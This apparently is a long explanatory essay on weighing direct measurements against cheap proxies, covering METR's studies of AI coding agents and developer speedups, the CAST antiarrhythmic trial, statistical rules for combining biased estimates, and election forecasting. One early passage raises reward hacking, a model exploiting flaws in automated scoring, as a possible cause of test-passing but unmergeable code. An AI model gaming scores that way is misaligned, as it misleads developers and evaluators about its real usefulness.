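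### Code that passes the tests but isn't ready to merge

METR ran a smaller study, *Research Update* (2025), before its comparison of automated tests with maintainers' decisions, which found an average gap of 24 points. In the smaller study, an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Its changes passed the tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 points. METR's researchers reviewed 15 of the changes by hand and judged that none was ready to merge.

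Only four of those 15 changes had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one didn't do what the task required. Apart from failures of basic function, these faults were about as common among the changes that passed as among those that failed. The sample is small, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that the tests gave little information about the other qualities a maintainer wants.

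The gap looks smaller if the target is the amount of work saved. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing change ready to merge, while the original tasks had taken the maintainers 1.3 hours on average. By that rough estimate, a passing change saved about two thirds of the work, not counting the time spent reviewing it.

The reviewers in 2025 were not maintainers of the projects, so METR could only assume that their judgment was closer to the target than the tests were. METR (2026) replaced them with real maintainers and told them to ignore missing tests, the one fault that all four passing changes had shared. The gap was still 18 points in one project and 23 in another, so one unusually strict project can't explain it. The result was much the same when METR counted a change as acceptable if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to mergeable.

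The tests may also reject valid changes because, as OpenAI points out, developers write them to check one particular fix. METR had assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests, which would overstate the gap if some of those changes were good. When maintainers reviewed failed changes for 27 issues, they found a valid change for only one issue. With so few issues, the true rate could be as high as 19%, but correcting for the observed rate barely changed METR's results.

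Goodhart's law is another plausible cause, since AI developers train models on problems that a program can score. *Research Update* warned that improving scores on such benchmarks might increase reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the scoring, without making software developers correspondingly more productive. Cheating during the evaluation can't explain the 2025 result, because the agent couldn't see the tests and METR discarded runs in which it had found the human solution online.

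If training were the cause, the gap should widen as developers do more of it. METR estimates that the gap widened by 9.6 points a year, but the trend differed greatly between projects. The gap widened by 21 points a year (standard error 7.6) in Sphinx, a documentation tool, but narrowed by 12 points a year (standard error 10) in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. So there is good evidence that the tests measure something else, but not that training has made this worse.

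Maintainers' decisions are by definition a closer measure of whether a project would merge a change as submitted, but it is only an assumption that they are also a closer measure of how useful the code would be after revision.

### Developers who felt faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial in which AI tools made experienced developers' tasks take 19% longer. METR also collected several cheap estimates of this effect by asking outside experts and the 16 developers for forecasts, then asking the developers again afterwards.

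| Source | Change in completion time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts | −39% |
| 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers, before their tasks | −24% |
| Developers, after the study | −20% |
| Randomised trial, 246 tasks | +19% (interval from +2% to +39%) |

Noise can't explain this disagreement, because every proxy estimate is far outside the trial's interval. The developers could also judge roughly how long each task would take, since their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 with AI allowed and 0.59 without it. But we can't infer the effect of AI from these correlations, because multiplying all the forecasts for work with AI by the same factor, whether 0.76 or 1.19, would leave their correlation with the actual times unchanged.

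The same forecasts made the trial's estimate more accurate. In the raw data, tasks took 34% longer with AI allowed. But that group happened to get slightly harder tasks, judging by how long the developers had expected them to take without AI. Adjusting for this reduced the estimate to 19%. The adjustment was valid even though the developers were wrong about AI, because they made their forecasts before the random assignment. Prediction-powered inference similarly uses a proxy to correct for chance differences between samples.

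It is less clear what the developers' estimates measured. Screen recordings showed that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, reviewing the output and being idle. Some said the work took less effort, so they may have reported ease instead of speed. In *Does AI really make coding faster?*, Davison quotes Rush as saying the study doesn't fully explain the gap.

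The trial estimated AI's effect on the study's tasks more accurately than anyone's impression did, because random assignment made the two groups of tasks comparable. It is less certain that this holds for the developers' work as a whole. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes holding back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, as well as large, open-ended tasks on which AI might have helped more.

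This problem had become severe by the time of METR's follow-up study, which covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they were withholding some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Other developers refused to take part, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Some participants were less likely to finish a task when the study forbade AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Developers who worked on something else while an agent was running also found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

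Suppose AI saves a developer 5% of the time on 70% of their work and 50% on the other 30%. The average saving is 18.5%, but if the developer keeps all the tasks in the second group out of the trial, the trial will estimate 5%. Because of this selection, METR calls the follow-up's results very weak evidence of how much the speedup has grown since early 2025.

In the first study, the proxy estimates were wrong and the trial was fairly sound. In the second, the trial may be the main problem, and nobody knows whether the developers' own estimates are now closer to the truth. Transcripts of coding sessions are one possible substitute. In February, METR (2026) used a language model to estimate how long the work in 5,305 transcripts from seven of its staff would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of 1.5 to 13, which is too wide to settle the question.

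Surveys are cheap too, but METR (2026) notes that respondents struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. In its review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of the small sample and the framing of the questions.

Some disagreements disappear once we specify exactly what is being estimated. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster, while METR estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as before. If AI makes half of a company's work 12 times faster and leaves the other half unchanged, the company's work overall is only about 1.85 times faster, so both figures could be roughly right. METR gave the polls little weight, partly because speeding up individuals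 doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor. METR's own figure draws on Anthropic's benchmark index, another proxy, so neither number is a direct measurement.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

After a heart attack, the damaged heart often produces extra beats. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that these can turn into a fatal rhythm. It therefore seemed reasonable that drugs that suppress them would save lives. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes the study that tested this idea with encainide, flecainide and, later, moricizine.

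The researchers first gave each patient a drug to see whether it suppressed the extra beats. They then randomly assigned the patients whose extra beats it had suppressed to the drug or a placebo, so the proxy had already improved before the main comparison began. After ten months on average, 63 of 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to NEJM Journal Watch. The difference is about four standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be noise.

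A smaller trial of another such drug, lorcainide, showed the same pattern, and *Outcome based subgroup analysis* cites it as an example of misleading analysis. At week six, severe arrhythmias occurred in 2 of 24 patients on the drug and 13 of 34 on placebo, which looks like a clear success. But 9 of the 48 patients who had started on the drug had died, compared with 1 of 47 on placebo. The proxy left out patients who had died by week six because they could not have a heart recording.

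A proxy can predict deaths and still mislead about a drug's effect. Suppose severe heart damage causes both extra heartbeats and deaths, but the extra beats are harmless. Of 1,000 untreated patients, half have severe damage and a 6% risk of death, and half have mild damage and a 1% risk.

| | Severe damage | Mild damage | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent extra beats | 400 patients, 24 deaths | 100 patients, 1 death | 5% |
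| Few extra beats | 100 patients, 6 deaths | 400 patients, 4 deaths | 2% |

Patients with frequent extra heartbeats die two and a half times as often as other patients, so a doctor can use the beats to predict who is at risk. But a drug that removes every extra beat and does nothing else leaves the overall death rate at 3.5%, because the damage remains. If the drug instead has a side effect that kills another 5% of patients, the rate rises to 8.5%, even though the proxy has improved in everyone who had frequent extra beats.

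Statisticians use the term "surrogate paradox" for cases like this, where a treatment improves a proxy that correlates with better outcomes but makes the outcomes worse. It can happen even if extra beats cause some deaths, as long as the drug's other effects cause more deaths than suppressing the beats prevents. It can also happen if the drug suppresses beats mainly in patients for whom they are harmless. The example's numbers are invented to resemble the trial's, and researchers don't fully know how the real drugs caused the extra deaths.

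In this trial, unlike the other three cases, the direct measurement was of the target itself, because the aim of treatment was to keep patients alive. We therefore know which source was closer, at least for patients like those in the trial. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* adds that the trial of the third drug also ended early because of higher mortality. It is less certain how far the result applies to other patients. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* argues that treatment guidelines extended it to other heart conditions without relevant data, and notes that few patients in the trial had undergone procedures to restore blood flow to the heart.

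Developers face the same problem when they use a benchmark to choose between changes to a model. Across earlier models, benchmark scores and expert scores may correlate closely because better-trained models do well on both. General ability then plays the same role as heart damage in the example. The correlation can be good enough to forecast the expert score of a new model trained in the usual way. But a change aimed at the benchmark can raise the benchmark score without improving general ability, and developers can't detect this from the correlation.

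To forecast the effect of a change, a developer needs a calibration set of earlier changes whose effects on both the proxy and the target are known. Wesanekar and colleagues had such a set for Meta's recommendation models.

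## Setting the weights when the two disagree

Suppose a new model's 50% time horizon is 4 hours when measured on METR's tasks, while a benchmark index predicts 16 hours. The causes described in the previous section might explain the gap, but a forecaster often has to publish a figure before anyone has investigated them.

Errors in time horizons are multiplicative, so doublings are the easiest unit to use. The two figures are two doublings apart. If the direct measurement's standard error, s₁, is 0.7 doublings and the proxy's noise, s₂, is 0.3, with independent errors, then weighting by precision gives the proxy 84% of the weight and a composite of about 13 hours. The proxy gets this much weight because the 0.3 covers only its random error, not its bias.

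### Counting the bias as extra variance

If the proxy has bias b and gets weight w, the composite's mean squared error is

(1 − w)²s₁² + w²(s₂² + b²).

The forecaster doesn't know b but may know roughly how large such biases tend to be. Let t² be the average squared bias across similar cases, after subtracting any average error that past cases reveal. Replacing b² with t² and setting the slope to zero gives the proxy's best weight:

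w = s₁² / (s₁² + s₂² + t²).

*Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators* (Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues, 2022) gives the same formula for a known bias. It also adjusts the formula for correlated errors, as Bates and Granger do.

| | Weight on the proxy | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct measurement alone | 0% | 4.0 hours | 1.5 to 10.4 hours |
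| Composite with t = 1 doubling | 31% | 6.2 hours | 2.8 to 13.5 hours |
| Composite that ignores bias (t = 0) | 84% | 12.9 hours | 8.9 to 18.8 hours |

The result depends heavily on t, which the forecaster has to estimate from the proxy's past errors. Those errors include the noise in both sources, so the average of their squares is about s₁² + s₂² + t². If past errors were typically 1.26 doublings, then t² is 1.58 − 0.49 − 0.09, or about 1.

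The actual record for time horizons is too short to estimate t precisely. The four index predictions that can be checked against METR's measurements were off by 0.5 to 0.9 doublings. With the noise levels assumed here, that suggests a t of only about 0.2. But four errors are also compatible with any t from 0 to about 2.1, which would put the composite anywhere from 13 hours down to 4.6 hours.

Overestimating t is safer than underestimating it. A composite with this weight has a lower mean squared error than the direct measurement alone whenever b² is less than s₁² + s₂² + 2t². With t = 1, the proxy can be wrong by a factor of three before the composite becomes the worse choice, compared with a factor of 1.7 with t = 0. If the bias turns out to be zero, the composite with t = 1 still has half the direct measurement's mean squared error, though setting t = 0 would have cut that error by 84%.

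### Why the size of the gap doesn't change these weights

The formula for w contains s₁, s₂ and t but not the two estimates, so with normal errors and fixed variances, the weights are the same whether the sources nearly agree or differ by a factor of a thousand.

To see why, write the proxy's total variance as v = s₂² + t². The log-likelihood of a true value θ, given estimates y₁ and y₂, is, apart from a constant,

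−½[(θ − y₁)²/s₁² + (θ − y₂)²/v].

Completing the square splits the bracket into a parabola in θ, centred on the weighted average, and the term (y₁ − y₂)²/(s₁² + v), which doesn't contain θ. A large gap between y₁ and y₂ therefore lowers the probability of the data under the model by the same factor at every value of θ, so it changes neither the weights nor the width of the interval.

In the example, the expected spread of the gap is 1.26 doublings. The table holds the direct measurement at 4 hours and varies the proxy's forecast. The last two columns replace the normal model with a mixture in which one source has a 10% chance of being broken, meaning its error has a standard deviation of 5 doublings.

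| Gap, in standard deviations | Proxy's forecast | Normal errors | Proxy may be broken | Direct measurement may be broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6 hours | 5.2 hours | 5.2 hours | 5.4 hours |
| 3 | 55 hours | 9.0 hours | 5.5 hours | 27 hours |
| 10 | 24,000 hours | 60 hours | 4.7 hours | 17,000 hours |

Gaps of one standard deviation are common, and all three models give about the same answer for them. Under the normal model, a gap of at least three standard deviations occurs about once in 370 cases, so a forecaster who sees one should suspect the model. When the gap is ten standard deviations, the normal model gives 60 hours with an interval from 27 to 131, which excludes both of the estimates it combined.

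The mixture updates the chance that the source is broken based on the size of the gap. By Bayes' rule, an initial 10% chance falls to about 4% after a gap of one standard deviation, rises to about 65% after three, and is practically 100% after ten. The composite then depends almost entirely on the other source. Any distribution with heavy enough tails has a similar effect.

The gap shows that something is wrong, but not which source failed. The last two columns use the same data and differ only in which source the forecaster allowed to fail, yet at three standard deviations one answer is five times the other. If both sources are equally likely to fail, the combined estimate at ten standard deviations has two separate peaks, one near each figure, and an average of the two is not close to either. The forecaster therefore needs other evidence to choose between them. Signs of selective reporting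 would count against the index, and a result near the ceiling of METR's tasks would count against the measurement.

### Rules that react to the gap

Other rules set the proxy's weight according to the gap between it and the direct measurement. They are all based on the assumption that the direct measurement is unbiased, so any bias must be in the proxy.

The oldest method, test-then-pool, dates back at least to Bancroft (1944). The forecaster tests whether the two estimates differ significantly, uses the direct measurement alone if they do, and otherwise pools them as though the proxy had no bias. *Elastic Integrative Analysis of Randomized Trial and Real-World Data for Treatment Heterogeneity* (Yang, Zeng and Wang, 2020) develops a version for studying which patients benefit from chemotherapy after early lung cancer surgery. The only trial designed for that stage of the disease had about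 300 patients, too few to answer the question. A national cancer database could add evidence, but its patients hadn't been assigned treatment at random. The method uses the database only if it doesn't conflict with the trial.

In the time-horizon example, the cut-off at the 5% level is a proxy forecast of about 11.3 hours. The composite is 9.6 hours just below this cut-off and 4 hours just above it, so a trivial change in the index more than halves the published figure.

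Soft thresholding removes the jump. It pools as before while the gap between the proxy and the direct measurement is below a cut-off, and holds the composite at its cut-off value when the gap is larger. This limits how far the proxy can pull the composite. In *Adapting to Misspecification*, Armstrong, Kline and Sun (2023) choose the cut-off that brings the rule's performance as close as possible to that of a forecaster who knows a bound on the bias. The best cut-off is much lower than the usual 1.96 standard errors of the gap. Their approximate formula gives 0.90 here, which limits the composite to 6 hours however high the index goes.

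The plug-in rule, which Oberst and colleagues use as their reference, replaces t² in the weight formula with the squared gap. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille proposed an equivalent rule in 2020. Noise in the gap makes its square overstate the squared bias on average, so the rule is conservative.

Green and Strawderman (1991) shrink unbiased estimates towards biased ones when estimating several quantities at once. Each direct estimate moves towards its proxy by a fraction of the gap between them. With p quantities and a standard error of s for each direct estimate, that fraction is (p − 2)s² divided by the sum of the squared gaps. Suppose a model has direct and proxy scores for ten skills, each direct score has a standard error of 5 points and the typical gap is 10 points. Each direct score then moves by 8 × 25/1,000, or 20% of its gap. For three or more quantities, this kind of rule lowers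 the expected total squared error whatever the proxies' biases are. Oberst and colleagues note that it doesn't guarantee an improvement for any particular skill. Armstrong and colleagues point out that the argument doesn't apply to a single quantity, so a forecaster who wants only one time horizon can't use it.

Statisticians who design clinical trials face the same choice when they borrow data from earlier trials, and they usually express it as a prior distribution:

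- A power prior raises the earlier data's likelihood to a power between 0 and 1, which with normal errors divides its precision by a fixed factor. A power of 0.083 has the same effect as t = 1 in the example. If the power is fixed in advance, the weight again ignores the gap.
- A commensurate prior treats t itself as unknown and lets the gap inform it. If t is equally likely to be 0.2, 1 or 3 doublings, the proxy's average weight is 38% before the forecaster sees the two figures. A gap of half a doubling raises it to 51%, and a gap of two doublings lowers it to 23%.
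- A robust mixture prior combines an informative prior based on the earlier data with a vague one. The calculation with a possibly broken proxy works this way.

The next table applies the rules to three proxy forecasts, with the direct measurement still at 4 hours.

| Rule | Proxy says 8 hours | Proxy says 16 hours | Proxy says 64 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool, ignoring bias | 7.2 | 12.9 | 41.6 |
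| Fixed weight with t = 1 | 5.0 | 6.2 | 9.5 |
| Test-then-pool | 7.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Soft threshold | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Plug-in | 5.0 | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Commensurate prior | 5.4 | 5.5 | 4.7 |
| Robust mixture prior | 4.9 | 5.9 | 5.1 |

Under the last two rules and the plug-in rule, the index moves the composite less when its forecast is 64 hours than when it is 16. This is reasonable because a forecast so far from the measurement is more likely to be badly biased.

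### No rule wins at every bias

If the forecaster knows nothing about the bias, any weighting rule for a single quantity that sometimes does better than the direct measurement will sometimes do worse. Oberst and colleagues give a two-part argument for this.

A classic result in statistics is that, with normal errors, no estimator of a single mean has a lower mean squared error than the sample average at every true value. For example, if the proxy is just a constant somebody made up, moving the estimate towards it helps when the constant happens to be close to the truth and hurts otherwise. No rule for setting the weights can make the constant informative.

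The gap between the proxy and the direct measurement is the only evidence about the proxy's bias. If their errors are independent, the gap's variance is the sum of their variances, s₁² + s₂², which is never smaller than the direct measurement's own variance. The bias is therefore at least as hard to estimate as the target. Chen, Zhang and Ye (2021) show in *Minimax Rates and Adaptivity in Combining Experimental and Observational Data* that subtracting the whole gap from the proxy returns the direct measurement, so the proxy contributes nothing. To gain anything from the proxy, a forecaster has to subtract less than the whole gap, which is a bet that the bias is small.

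The mean squared errors below follow from the formulas for the time-horizon example. The direct measurement alone has a value of 1.

| Rule | No bias | Bias of 0.7 doublings | Bias of 1.5 doublings | Bias of 4 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool, ignoring bias | 0.16 | 0.87 | 3.43 | 23.5 |
| Fixed weight with t = 1 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.94 | 3.63 |
| Test-then-pool | 0.39 | 1.11 | 2.20 | 1.01 |
| Soft threshold | 0.31 | 0.70 | 1.39 | 1.68 |
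| Plug-in | 0.55 | 0.78 | 1.15 | 1.09 |

Test-then-pool does well when the bias is zero or very large, and badly in between. A bias of 0.7 doublings, equal to the direct measurement's standard error, is enough to make test-then-pool worse than the direct measurement alone. The test detects a bias of that size only 15% of the time. At 1.5 doublings, the test misses the bias half the time, and the forecaster then gives 84% of the weight to a figure that is wrong by a factor of 2.8.

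Oberst and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. When both estimates had the same standard error, the plug-in rule beat the direct estimate as long as the bias was below about two standard errors, and four of the five rules they compared did worst when it was three to five standard errors. The plug-in rule tolerated more bias than the other four in every setting they tried, and no other rule had both a better best case and a better worst case.

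A larger sample doesn't remove the problem. As the sample grows, the direct measurement's standard error shrinks, so a smaller bias becomes the one that is both hard to detect and large enough to do harm. Mani and colleagues compare this shrinking bias with the correlation threshold for PPI++, which also shrinks with the sample. These rules appear to have almost no downside in large-sample theory when the bias is held fixed, because enough direct measurements will eventually reveal it.

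Chen and colleagues are more optimistic about the same trade-off. They show that someone who knew a bound on the bias could do nearly as well as possible by pooling if the bound is below the direct measurement's standard error and discarding the proxy otherwise. Their soft-threshold rule comes close to this without requiring the bound, up to constant factors and a factor that grows slowly with the sample size. Oberst and colleagues object that such factors matter in practice. In their simulations, this rule was the only one whose losses didn't fade as the bias became obvious.

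Using real data, Armstrong and colleagues compare two estimates of how much an extra newspaper raises voter turnout. The cautious estimate is 0.43 percentage points (standard error 0.14), and the more precise but possibly biased one is 0.26 (standard error 0.09). The two don't differ significantly at the 5% level, so test-then-pool combines them and gives 0.24, while the soft threshold gives 0.36. In the worst case, the soft threshold's mean squared error is 25% above the cautious estimate's. The corresponding figure for test-then-pool is 87% in their results table but 75% in their text.

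Soft thresholding becomes riskier when the proxy is far more precise than the direct measurement. With the 100 expert grades and 10,000 automated grades from the assistant example, its mean squared error could reach about 3.4 times that of the experts alone. Armstrong and colleagues suggest then capping the worst-case mean squared error, for example at 50% above the direct estimate's. An evaluator with items graded both ways can do better by measuring the bias and correcting it.

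For time horizons, a fixed weight with a generous t seems the most sensible default, because people who follow benchmark indices know something about their errors. They would be surprised to find an index off by a factor of 16, but not by a factor of two. Allowing a small chance that the index is broken limits the damage to the forecast if the error does turn out to be that large. The plug-in rule suits a forecaster who has no past record to use, while test-then-pool is hard to justify.

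### Intervals need a stated limit on the bias

A composite may have a smaller error than the direct measurement, but that alone doesn't justify a much narrower interval. Chen and colleagues prove that an interval can't adapt to an unknown bias the way an estimate can. To be valid for every possible bias, it has to be about as wide as the direct measurement's interval, even if the bias is zero. The narrower interval for the 6.2-hour composite is valid only on average over biases of the assumed size.

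Choosing the interval after a test is especially misleading. In the newspaper example, a nominal 95% interval chosen this way would contain the true value only 67% of the time at the worst bias. The cautious estimate's full-width interval, centred on the soft-threshold estimate, contained the true value between 93% and 98% of the time.

Another option is to report how much bias a conclusion can withstand. Lin, Bickel and Ding (2026), in *Introducing the b-value*, widen the interval as the assumed limit on the bias rises, and record the limit at which the result stops being significant. Suppose someone uses the pooled estimate of 12.9 hours to claim that the model's horizon exceeds 6 hours. The claim holds at the 95% level only if the index's bias is below about 0.77 doublings, or a factor of 1.7. Dividing this limit by the direct measurement's standard error gives a b-value of 1.1. Three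 of the four past predictions missed by more than 0.77 doublings, two in one direction and one in the other, so the claim is weak. Lin and colleagues recommend basing the b-value on the soft-threshold estimate, because its interval stops widening at large biases.

### From an estimate to a decision

Suppose a developer must add safeguards if a model's horizon exceeds 8 hours. The direct measurement is 4 hours and the proxy estimate is 16. If the developer thinks missing a dangerous model is much worse than a false alarm, that is a good reason to add safeguards early, but not to estimate the horizon at 16 hours.

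The relative harm of the two errors should set the threshold for acting. If missing a model whose horizon exceeds 8 hours is k times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should add the safeguards whenever the probability that the horizon exceeds 8 hours is above 1/(1 + k), which is 10% for k = 9. The composite with t = 1 has a centre of 6.2 hours and a standard error of 0.58 doublings, so the probability is about 26% and the developer should add the safeguards. With this standard error, the 10% threshold corresponds to a composite of 4.8 hours.

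Acting when the more alarming number exceeds 8 hours leads to the same decision here, but not always.

| Direct measurement | Proxy | Composite | Chance that the horizon exceeds 8 hours | Threshold on the composite | More alarming number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 16 hours | 6.2 hours | 26% | Act | Act |
| 2 hours | 9 hours | 3.2 hours | 1% | Don't act | Act |
| 7 hours | 7 hours | 7.0 hours | 37% | Act | Don't act |

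The last row matters most for safety. When both estimates are 7 hours, there is still a substantial chance that the true value is above 8, but neither estimate triggers the alarm.

The composite's threshold also performs better over many models. If the true horizon is 2 hours, it raises a false alarm about 1.5% of the time, compared with 3% when using the higher of the two numbers. If the true horizon is 8 hours, it triggers 90% of the time, compared with 75%. These figures assume that t = 1 is right. Using the higher number also overstates the horizon by half a doubling on average, even if neither source is biased upward, and each added proxy increases the overstatement.

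Developers sometimes have a reason to favour the higher number, because direct measurements of capability tend to be too low. A model that completes a task in testing can do it, but a model that fails might have succeeded with better tools or more attempts. In that case, the developer should estimate the bias and raise the direct measurement by that amount before combining it with the proxy. Taking the higher number instead would correct for the bias only when the proxy was higher, and the size of the correction would depend on the proxy's own error.

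## How composites have done in elections, economics and social policy

Forecasters in these three fields have combined direct measurements with more easily obtained proxies for decades, and unlike most evaluators of AI models, they eventually learn whether they were right. A fair comparison using their records can show whether a composite was more accurate than its sources.

A fair test of a composite uses forecasts made in advance, with the components and weights also chosen in advance. Someone who chooses them after seeing the result can nearly always find a combination that would have worked. Graefe, Armstrong and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing the 2016 U.S. Presidential Election Popular Vote Forecasts*, recommend fixing the combining procedure before making any forecasts and not changing it afterwards.

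A fair comparison also needs forecasts based on information available by the same date. The Wall Street Journal's survey of economists comes out about two weeks before the official GDP estimate. So when the Atlanta Fed compared the survey with its own model in *GDPNow and Then* (2016), it used the model's forecast from the 12th of the month or earlier, not its last one.

The fair benchmark for a composite is the component a sensible forecaster would have chosen in advance, usually the one with the best record. Beating a component picked at random proves little for an equal-weight composite, because the error of a simple average can never exceed the average of the individual errors. If the forecasts fall on both sides of the truth, their errors partly cancel, and if they all fall on the same side, the two figures are equal. Comparing the composite with the component that turned out best is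 too strict, because nobody knew beforehand which one that would be.

### Polls and fundamentals

In election forecasting, the direct measurement is a costly poll of how people plan to vote. The cheap proxies are the fundamentals, such as economic growth and how long the president's party has been in office. A poll measures opinion on the day it is taken, so polls become a more direct measure of the election-day vote as the election approaches.

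*An Updated Dynamic Bayesian Forecasting Model for the 2020 Election* (Heidemanns, Gelman and Morris, 2020) describes a model for The Economist that gives polls more weight as election day approaches. The model first forecasts the election-day result in each state from the fundamentals and past results, then uses Bayes' rule to update that forecast with polls. It assumes that opinion follows a random walk, moving a small unpredictable distance each day, so an early poll is weak evidence about election day.

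In a simplified version with one national race and normal errors, the weight on the polls is

f² / (f² + p² + d²T),

where f is the standard error of the fundamentals forecast, p is the error of the polling average, d is the typical daily movement in opinion and T is the number of days left. Suppose f is 3 points, p is 1.5 and d is 0.3. The fundamentals point to 49% for a candidate, and the polls stay at 52% throughout.

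| Days left | Weight on the polls | Forecast | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 31% | 49.9% | 2.5 points |
| 100 | 44% | 50.3% | 2.2 points |
| 30 | 65% | 50.9% | 1.8 points |
| 7 | 76% | 51.3% | 1.5 points |
| 0 | 80% | 51.4% | 1.3 points |

The fundamentals still get a fifth of the weight on the last day because p includes errors that all polls share, which more polling doesn't reduce. If p covered only sampling error, say 0.5 points, the polls would get 97% of the weight. The real model has error terms for shared polling mistakes at the national and state level. It also adjusts for each pollster's usual lean, for whether it interviews by telephone or online, and for whether it corrects for the party make-up of its sample.

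The fundamentals forecast depends on few cases. The economic index in Morris (2020), *Innovations in poll aggregation and election forecasting*, combines eight variables and covers 1940 to 2016, a period with only 20 presidential elections.

In 2020 the polls overestimated Joe Biden. Gelman and Morris (2020), in *Comparing election outcomes to our forecast and to the previous election*, report that their state forecasts were off by about 2.5 points on average. Their model's error terms allowed for polling bias in either direction, which widened the intervals but couldn't correct the bias toward Biden. Some of the errors were in the same places as in 2016, so a correction based on past errors might have helped. Gelman and Morris also point out that adding 2 points to Hillary Clinton's 2016 share in every state would have forecast the result about as well as their analysis of polls. That isn't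 a fair test, because nobody knew beforehand that the right number was 2.

Most state results fell inside their 95% intervals, which Gelman and Morris attributed to luck. Forecast errors are correlated across states, so a slightly worse result for Biden would have put many states outside their intervals. For the same reason, the 50 state results from one election amount to far fewer than 50 independent tests of the forecast.

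*Predicting elections* (Graefe, 2018) compares the sources more directly, using forecasts from the same day in the four elections from 2004 to 2016. The average error was 1.5 points for the polls, 1.6 for the typical expert and 3.2 for the average of five fundamentals models. An equally weighted average of all three had an average error of 1.2 points.

A source with twice the error of the others can improve an average if it errs in the opposite direction. If the polls are a points too high and the fundamentals are b points too low, their average is off by half the difference between a and b, which is less than the polls' error as long as b is less than 3a. In 2004 and 2016, the polls and experts overestimated the Democrats while the fundamentals underestimated them, and the average of all three beat both the polls and the experts. In 2008 and 2012, all three underestimated the Democrats,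 and the average didn't beat both the polls and the experts.

The fundamentals favoured the Republicans in all four elections, so part of the gain came from one bias cancelling another, which may not continue. The forecasts from all five models were published in advance, but Graefe chose the models and the equal weights afterwards.

### PollyVote's record

PollyVote has published combined forecasts of US presidential elections since 2004. It averages the forecasts within each method, then gives every method equal weight. Graefe and colleagues defend the equal weights partly with a study of six econometric models over ten elections, in which the models that did best in one election tended to do badly in the next. On the eve of the 2004, 2008 and 2012 elections, PollyVote's forecasts of the two-party vote (each main candidate's share of the votes cast for either of them) were off by 0.3, 0.7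 and 0.9 points.

The next table gives average errors in points over the last 100 days before the election. Index models use ratings of the candidates on matters such as leadership and handling of issues. Citizen forecasts come from asking ordinary people who they think will win.

| Method | 1992–2012 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Polling averages | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| Econometric models | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Experts (from 2004) | 1.5 | 2.1 |
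| Index models (from 2008) | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| Prediction markets | 1.3 | 4.8 |
| Citizen forecasts | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| PollyVote | 1.0 | 1.9 |

The first column overstates the composite's performance. Graefe and colleagues calculated the 1992–2000 results after those elections, and according to PollyVote's *Evidence-based election forecasting since 2004*, the project added index models and citizen forecasts only before the 2012 and 2016 elections.

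In 2016 the PollyVote composite was less accurate than polls, econometric models and citizen forecasts. The fair benchmark for a composite is the method with the best past record. That was citizen forecasts, so the benchmark beat PollyVote. But prediction markets had a past record only 0.1 points worse, and anyone who picked them would have been off by 4.8 points.

The composite did poorly because its components shared a bias. Combined polls overestimated Clinton's vote share on all but about three of the 100 days, and 75 of 77 expert forecasts also overestimated it. The composite's error was 1.9 points, compared with an average of 2.3 for its six components, so combining them cancelled little of the error.

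PollyVote then merged markets, experts and citizen forecasts into one component, so that these expectation-based forecasts no longer made up half the total, and added naive forecasts such as an even split of the vote. Graefe (2023) reports in *Embrace the differences* that the revised method's error averaged 0.8 points over the five elections from 2004 to 2020, compared with 1.2 for citizen forecasts, the best component. However, only the 2020 election came after the revision. The revised method's error was 8% lower than the original's, which implies about 0.87 points for the original. If that figure includes the 1.9 points from 2016, the original's error averaged about 0.6 points over the other four elections, including 2020.

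The 2024 election is a cleaner test because PollyVote used the same method as in 2020. *The PollyVote Forecast for the 2024 US Presidential Election* (Graefe, 2024) lists every component's forecast on 8 October. Kamala Harris won about 49.2% of the two-party vote, based on vote shares in the American Presidency Project's *Real Clear Politics Average Accuracy Record*.

| Component | Forecast for Harris | Error |
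|---|---|---|
| Polls | 51.5% | 2.3 points |
| Expectations | 51.2% | 2.0 points |
| Models | 50.4% | 1.2 points |
| Naive forecasts | 49.9% | 0.7 points |
| PollyVote | 50.8% | 1.6 points |

All four components overestimated Harris's vote share, so their errors did not cancel out, and PollyVote's error equalled their average error. PollyVote was more accurate than the polls but less accurate than the models. The citizen forecasts, which had the best record of any single component, put Harris at 49.5%, only 0.3 points too high. Graefe suggested at the time that these forecasts might be a sign that the polls were overestimating her, but equal weighting gave them little influence on the combined forecast.

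The polls became more accurate as the 2024 election approached. The RealClearPolitics average gave Harris 51.1% of the two-party vote on 8 October and about 50.1% at the end, when its error was 0.8 points. AAPOR's *Task Force on 2024 Pre Election Polling Report Executive Summary* (2025) found that public polls were more accurate than in 2016 or 2020, though ABC7 New York's *2024 polls were accurate but still underestimated Trump* says they had low error and medium bias.

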